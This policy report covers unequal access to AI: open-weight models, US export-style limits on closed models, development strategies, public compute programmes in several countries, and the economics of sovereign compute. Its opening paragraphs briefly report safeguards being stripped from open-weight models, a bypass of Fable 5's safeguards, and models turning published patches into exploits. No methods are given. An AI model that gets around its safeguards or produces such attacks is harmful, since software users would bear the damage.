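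Nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released, which protects users but also leaves the model available to criminals. CAISI notes that anyone who hosts such a model can get around its safeguards, and the House committees say removing them costs a few thousand dollars in computing. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the update. The committees also cite reports that an attacker used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model to break into several large South Korean banks.

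Defenders of open weights can reply that a model's risk should be judged against what attackers could do without it. In June 2026, a reported method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards led it to identify several software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes tests in which many weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same ones. The reply holds for routine tasks that many models can do, but not when an open model reaches a dangerous capability that attackers could not otherwise get. The Firefox result suggests that this is no longer hypothetical.

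### Access limited by permission

A government can block access to a closed model even for users who can afford it. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5, the US government ordered the company to deny both models to foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes this as the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to advanced AI models. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply and could not check its users' nationality in time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

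The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day. Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers for defensive cybersecurity, went first to a set of American organizations, while international partners waited.

At the government's request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and it launched the model broadly only after the administration agreed, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). In July, CNBC's sources said the White House was deciding which organizations could use the newest models, according to ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official denied that the White House approves releases.

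In August the U.S. administration completed a framework for testing advanced models before release. The framework is nominally voluntary and exempts open-weight models from American companies, according to *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026). The administration has not published the text. The unknowns listed in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) include which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing them with foreign governments.

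Little is known about the effect on users abroad. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the US government, alleging that the loss of access for its Canadian teams had significantly hurt its business. HSF Kramer advises companies to plan for the sudden loss of American models. The June order is a poor test of how much damage such a loss would do, because few customers can have come to rely on a model in three days and the order did not cover Anthropic's older models. A similar order against a model that foreign hospitals or banks had used for a year would be far more disruptive.

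The episode gives foreign users more reason to favor open weights, and Stratfor's *Laissez Faire Licensing* warns that such limits may help Chinese developers win sales abroad.

### "Small AI" or lasting dependence

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* describes three ways countries can benefit from AI: adopting existing tools, adapting them to local needs, and advancing the technology by building frontier models and infrastructure. Each requires more money and skill than the one before. The Bank recommends that developing countries start with adoption and expects adaptation to bring them the largest gains. It is especially hopeful about "small AI", cheap tools for specific tasks that work through text messages, voice calls or basic phones, even where power and internet access are limited.

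On this view, the concentration of AI development has an advantage for poorer countries, because they can customize a model that someone else spent billions of dollars to build. But the World Bank reports that about 900 million people in sub-Saharan Africa are offline, and neither cheaper APIs nor open weights will reach them directly.

Marciniak, who writes about the European Union, worries more about what happens after adoption. Once an organization has fitted its data, procedures and staff training to one supplier's products, switching becomes expensive, and the supplier can set terms the customer has little power to negotiate. A ministry that builds a farm advice service on a foreign API could save money for years and then find that the price has doubled or the model is no longer available.

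The two positions agree on more than they seem to, since the Bank also warns of dependency and advises countries to make sure their systems work with several providers. They disagree mainly over whether adapting other people's models builds the skills to do more later or uses up the money and talent needed to do so. South Korea's experience fits the optimistic view, but the country was already rich and technically advanced. A better test would be whether poorer countries that adapt models now go on to train their own, and it is too early to tell.

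### Measured gains and who gets them

The Bank reports visible gains in medical screening, weather forecasts for farmers and lesson planning. It attributes the gains in public services largely to predictive AI, which predates generative AI and estimates things such as tomorrow's rainfall. The gains show that countries can benefit from AI without building frontier models, but they are weak evidence about generative AI.

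*Generative AI at Work* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, offers more direct evidence. It covers about 5,000 customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines, at an American software company. An assistant built on an OpenAI model raised the number of problems they solved per hour by 15% on average, and by about 30% among the less experienced. Neither the agents nor their employer had trained the model. The study does not establish how much of the gain reached the agents' pay. Marciniak makes the general point that gains from higher output can go to wages, lower prices or profit, and that firms with market power can keep more of them.

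Firms in richer countries use AI more. According to the World Bank, about 23% of formal firms in India report using it, compared with 43% in the United States, and the difference is larger for advanced applications.

Firm size matters at least as much. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 41% of firms with 250 or more employees used AI in 2024, compared with 11% of those with 10 to 49. In 2025 the figures were 55% and 17%, so the gap grew from 30 to 38 percentage points, while the ratio fell from 3.7 to 3.2. The survey covers older kinds of AI as well as generative AI, and it leaves out firms with fewer than 10 employees, which make up the majority of firms.

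Small firms also get different results from the same tool. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2024), Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave a random selection of 640 Kenyan small-business owners an AI adviser on WhatsApp. It had no significant effect on average, but businesses that had been doing well before the experiment improved and those that had been doing badly got worse.

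## What public computing programmes can and cannot change

The last premise of the 2023 framework is that open systems and subsidized resources help. A government can pay for computing power that a university lab or a start-up could not afford, but it has to choose who gets it, and its budget is small compared with what companies spend. Whether this helps also depends on which gap the government wants to narrow. American public compute goes to people working in the United States, so it may help a small American college catch up with a large one while leaving Kenya further behind.

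### How the American programme works

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) began as a pilot in 2024 under the National Science Foundation (NSF). It gives users free access to a pool of other organizations' machines. Jamison (2026) counts more than 25 companies and nonprofits among its partners in *NSF Creates Operations Center for AI Research Resource*. According to *Using NAIRR Pilot for AI Research* (2026), UCR Research Computing's guide for Californian researchers, the pool includes clusters with hundreds of A100 or H100 GPUs, experimental chips from smaller makers, and credits for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

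Applicants to the NAIRR Pilot can submit a proposal of less than three pages at any time of year. The NAIRR Pilot (2025) requires the project to have an AI component and everyone on it to work through an eligible organization physically located in the United States. Universities, nonprofits and government agencies qualify, as do start-ups and small businesses with federal grants. Microsoft, which contributes resources, encourages applications from rural areas, minority-serving institutions and states that receive little federal research money.

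At least two reviewers read each proposal in the NAIRR Pilot's monthly rounds. A committee with members from every resource provider then matches the successful projects to machines. A full award lasts twelve months. Teams that only want to test their code can get access for up to three months, after a review of about two weeks.

The NAIRR pilot supported about 900 research teams and educators in all 50 states in its first two and a half years, according to Allen and Taufer. They also report that from 2014 to 2023, before the pilot began, researchers at R1 universities, the most research-intensive category, made up about 71% of users of national computing resources and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time. R1 universities also employ many of the people who would want these resources, so their share alone does not show that reviewers favoured them.

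In June 2025 Congress had not yet fully authorized or funded NAIRR, according to *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure* (2025). NSF has since moved to make NAIRR permanent. In September 2026 NSF awarded $35 million for an operations centre, which the San Diego Supercomputer Center will run with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The operations centre will run the NAIRR portal, train users and move suitable parts of the pilot into a lasting system.

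A month earlier, NSF had announced a separate $100 million programme of regional hubs, which state and local governments, universities, companies and philanthropies will build together. Regional differences are large even among R1 universities, where Allen and Taufer put median spending on computing research at $6.1 million in states covered by NSF's programme for less-funded regions and $14.9 million elsewhere. But some existing support may end as the new money arrives, because NSF's current award for ACCESS, an older programme that shares supercomputers across all sciences, runs out in 2027.

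### From an award to actual research

Awarding access to a resource does not guarantee that anyone uses it. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined the public terms of ten programmes that give academics access to AI, including NAIRR and several run by companies. Six did not state how long access lasts, and seven reported no measure of use or results. Five to seven, depending on how one reads the terms, did not assign liability.

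Lavinda also describes trying to use a free 25-seat workspace from an AI company. Her university required a review even for free tools, and 18 days after requesting one she had received only an automated ticket. One case is weak evidence about universities in general, but administrative capacity could plausibly affect how soon researchers can use an award. A university with a legal team and an established review process can start research with an award quickly, while researchers elsewhere may first have to find out who can approve it.

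Some public programmes have stricter rules for their users. DiRAC, a British service for theoretical physics and astronomy, gives successful applicants credits that expire every quarter. It reviews small projects that use less than 50% of their allocation and large ones that use less than 80%. *FAIR-Compute* (Zachariadis, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) describes this system, drawing on interviews with seven organizations that run or fund research computing in Britain.

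Labs do not always use all the computing time they reserve. A lab that reserves 100 GPUs for ten hours but computes on them for only four has occupied 1,000 GPU-hours and used 400. Most systems charge for all 1,000, so a machine can appear fully used while much of it sits idle.

Better scheduling can shorten waits on a fixed budget. In a simulation with artificial jobs modelled on those of an American university cluster, Zachariadis and colleagues compared first come, first served with a tuned priority rule. The priority rule cut the average wait from 113 minutes to 83 on the same hardware, though utilization fell slightly. They deliberately made the simulated cluster busy, so a quieter machine would gain less.

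### Europe, Britain and India

Britain buys chips for its AI Research Resource and places them at universities. The largest machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, opened in 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips. Zachariadis and colleagues conclude that slow manual review, rather than hardware, limits how far allocation can grow across British research computing. The DiRAC supercomputing facility assesses about 67 applications in each round, judging the science and the computing request separately, and applicants wait months for an answer.

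In India, private cloud companies own the chips and the government pays part of the hourly price. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (Syed, Silaghi and colleagues, 2026) puts the IndiaAI Mission's capacity at 34,381 GPUs across 14 providers. If the average chip matches an H100, that is about 0.2% of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide through 2025. In 2025 the Indian government gave the subsidized price as about 65 rupees an hour, less than a dollar. It also allotted 4,096 H100s, about 12% of the programme's GPUs, to one start-up, Sarvam AI, to build a national language model. A programme can therefore widen access and still concentrate a sizeable share of its capacity in one firm.

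The European Union's AI factories combine public supercomputers with technical help. Start-ups and small firms can apply for free computing time. The EU had selected 19 of them by October 2025, though much work remains between selecting a site and running chips there. Its planned gigafactories would have about 100,000 advanced chips each, and the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for them in February 2025.

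For now, all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to contain less computing power than one Amazon site in Indiana that serves Anthropic, according to *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026).

### Help across borders

Poorer countries depend more on promised funding. Syed and colleagues report that 49 African countries have endorsed a $60 billion Africa AI Fund, but they list it among announced commitments, and endorsing a fund does not give researchers GPUs. By contrast, they report that a $300 million investment by the US International Development Finance Corporation in Africa Data Centres created 31.3 megawatts of capacity and about 100 direct jobs. That capacity is not reserved for AI or for researchers.

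Companies also offer credits, usually for a limited time. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reports that Amazon's credits run in 12-month cycles, after which researchers must compete again. The same study found no documented research access programme at Cassava Technologies, a large African technology company.

Physicists have shown that countries can pool computers. Members of the Worldwide LHC Computing Grid, which processes data from the particle collider near Geneva, pledge capacity and use a common benchmark to compare machines. A similar scheme for AI would be technically feasible, but a country with no GPUs has nothing to pledge, so richer members or donors would have to pay its share.

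### $100 million against $670 billion

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy expect the biggest American technology companies to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026. NSF's $100 million for regional hubs is about 0.015% of that. A 100,000-GPU cluster costs $3 billion to $5 billion, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), so the hub money would pay for 2% to 3% of one. A programme of this size cannot noticeably change the ratio between public and private compute.

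The $100 million looks much larger next to the computing most academics use. At $3 an hour, it would rent about 3,800 H100s for a year. That would give 950 research groups four GPUs each, the median number used for an accepted paper in Hao and colleagues' study. Alternatively, the money would pay for about eight training runs the size of Kimi K2.5's. The real numbers will be lower because the hubs also have to train people.

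Even a small award can change what a group attempts. Suppose a lab with four GPUs has an experiment that would take them eight months. With 32 rented GPUs, the lab could finish in one month for about $70,000. Without the rented GPUs, it might never start the experiment. Public compute probably does the most good for projects like this, which are too big for a lab's own hardware and far too small to matter to a frontier company.

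### Why cheap electricity is not enough

Some governments hope to sell computing power abroad rather than only subsidize it at home. In the World Bank working paper *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, Lokshin (2026) asks whether developing countries with cheap energy could do so. His model estimates the cost of an hour of computing in each of 85 countries from the prices of hardware, electricity and buildings. It excludes energy subsidies because they would make some countries look cheaper than they are.

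The model then estimates what a foreign buyer would pay. Training can take place anywhere, but answering users' requests from far away causes delays, which the model counts as a cost. It also adds a premium when the buyer does not trust the seller's country to protect data, keep its rules stable or stay on good terms with the buyer's government.

Hardware makes up roughly 90% of the cost of computing, and its price is much the same everywhere. Production costs therefore differ between countries by only 12% to 20%, so a small added cost can cancel the savings from buying abroad. If an hour of computing costs $2.00 in the buyer's country and $1.70 in a cheaper one, an 18% premium for distrust on the cheaper price cancels the saving. In Lokshin's results, distrust among buyers in rich countries eliminates nearly all of developing countries' potential exports.

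Borrowing costs matter for the same reason. If an operator in a developing country pays ten percentage points more for capital than an American hyperscaler, each GPU-hour costs about $0.29 more. A simple calculation supports this figure, since ten percent of $25,000 of hardware is $2,500 a year, or about $0.29 for each of the year's 8,760 hours. The extra $0.29 is about four times the difference in electricity costs among the twenty cheapest producers.

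Kyrgyzstan fits this account because it is the cheapest potential producer in the model, yet it has 5 megawatts of data centres and almost no foreign investment in them. Malaysia, India and Brazil attract far more investment, although their costs rank in the middle. But investors may prefer large markets and good networks, which would produce much the same pattern. A $4 billion project is installing 50,000 GPUs in Armenia, which suggests that a small country can still attract large projects.

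The narrow spread in production costs is the most reliable result, because it follows from the global price of chips. The effect of distrust is harder to estimate because nobody can observe its price directly. Some other inputs are also judgments, such as the grid-quality scores in Lokshin's *Reproducibility package for Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (2026), which he assigned himself.

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy use a separate financial model and also find that electricity prices are secondary, but they emphasize speed. They estimate that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life, a larger loss than if its electricity price doubled. Subsidies have to be very large to make much difference. A government with little money may therefore do better to speed up permits and grid connections, although it cannot earn foreign buyers' trust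 as quickly.

### Should a poor country build its own?

In *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, written for the Center for Global Development, Grigorian (2026) argues against costly national projects on fiscal grounds. Public debt is already high in much of the developing world, and governments often measure the full budgetary cost of AI industrial policy poorly. He recommends that they improve governance and help businesses use existing AI productively.

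In many developing economies, wages and debt service take up to 80% of public spending, according to Sirimanne and Tesfachew's *How developing countries can make the most of AI*. A large computing cluster would compete with schools and clinics for the rest, and its chips would lose value quickly as faster ones came out. The World Bank warns that tax breaks for cloud and data-centre companies, which may look cheaper because they require no direct spending, can leave the public with much of the risk and companies with much of the return. It cites one tax holiday for foreign companies that lasts until 2047.

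Computing clusters also emit carbon dioxide, and the amount depends heavily on the local grid. Syed and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 1,024 GPUs would emit 14,330 tons a year in Bangladesh, 1,964 in Kenya and 412 in Sweden. They assume the same inefficient building in each country, so the differences come only from the power supply. Renting computing power from Sweden would therefore produce far lower emissions than running the cluster in Bangladesh.

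The best argument for domestic capacity is that it protects a country from being cut off. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* reports that fear of an American "kill switch" over AI models has strengthened other countries' case for domestic capacity, and the June 2026 order against Fable 5 showed that a cutoff can happen within hours. Commercial returns do not include the value of this protection. Brookings' *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (2026) also lists resilience and the inclusion of local languages among the often legitimate aims of sovereign AI, but warns that it can also be used for protectionism.

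This argument justifies much less computing capacity than many national plans call for. The compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves roughly every eight months, so *Sovereign by necessity?* concludes that a determined state can always build a model that matches the previous year's best. Matching the current frontier, however, is projected to cost one to three billion dollars per model by late 2027. A country that only wants to keep essential services running could host an open-weight model on tens or hundreds of GPUs.

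*The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) finds that in Brazil and Mexico, hardware cost and efficiency limit domestic training more than export controls do. *Programmable Sovereignty* proposes that countries pool a deliberately small amount of compute, enough to make their dependence reversible.

A modest computing reserve would not make a country independent, because the country would still need foreign chips and spare parts. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* finds that products sold as "sovereign" by Nvidia, Microsoft and others often change how buyers depend on those companies without ending that dependence. Still, a country with its own machines installed has more time to respond to a cutoff than one that rents everything from abroad. An indebted government can justify a small reserve for hosting models much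 more easily than an attempt to train a frontier model.

### What would show that a gap had narrowed

A public computing programme can produce high economic returns without narrowing the resource gap. An evaluation of Britain's research supercomputers, which Zachariadis and colleagues cite, estimated benefits of 6.5 to 19.5 times the cost over ten years. A programme could achieve that by giving all its computing time to the best-equipped universities, which would widen the gap between them and everyone else.

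Public computing programmes would do better to start by publishing applications, refusals and computing time by type of institution. Suppose R1 universities receive 71% of awards. If they also submit 71% of applications, the review process is probably not holding smaller colleges back, and help with writing proposals might do more good than changing the selection rules. If they submit only half of applications, reviewers may be favouring them, or their proposals may be stronger.

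Programmes would also need to track whether recipients use their awards. Lavinda suggests recording, among other things, how many recipients ever start, how long they wait and whether they continue.

To find out what the computing time achieved, an evaluator needs a comparison group. Winning applicants may already have been stronger, so comparing all winners with all losers would exaggerate the benefit. A fairer method would compare applicants who barely passed the cutoff with those who barely missed it. Alternatively, the programme could draw lots among proposals that reviewers rated equally, and the evaluator could compare the winners and losers of the draw. Two years later, the evaluator could check who had finished the planned experiment and whether the refused applicants had rented GPUs elsewhere. If most of them had, the main effect of the programme was to save its winners money.

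Researchers cannot yet do this with British data. Zachariadis and colleagues asked operators for anonymized job logs and, where possible, the reasons for rejected applications. Because of privacy, paperwork and the effort involved, operators did not release any dataset on workable terms before the project ended, so the scheduling simulation used American records.
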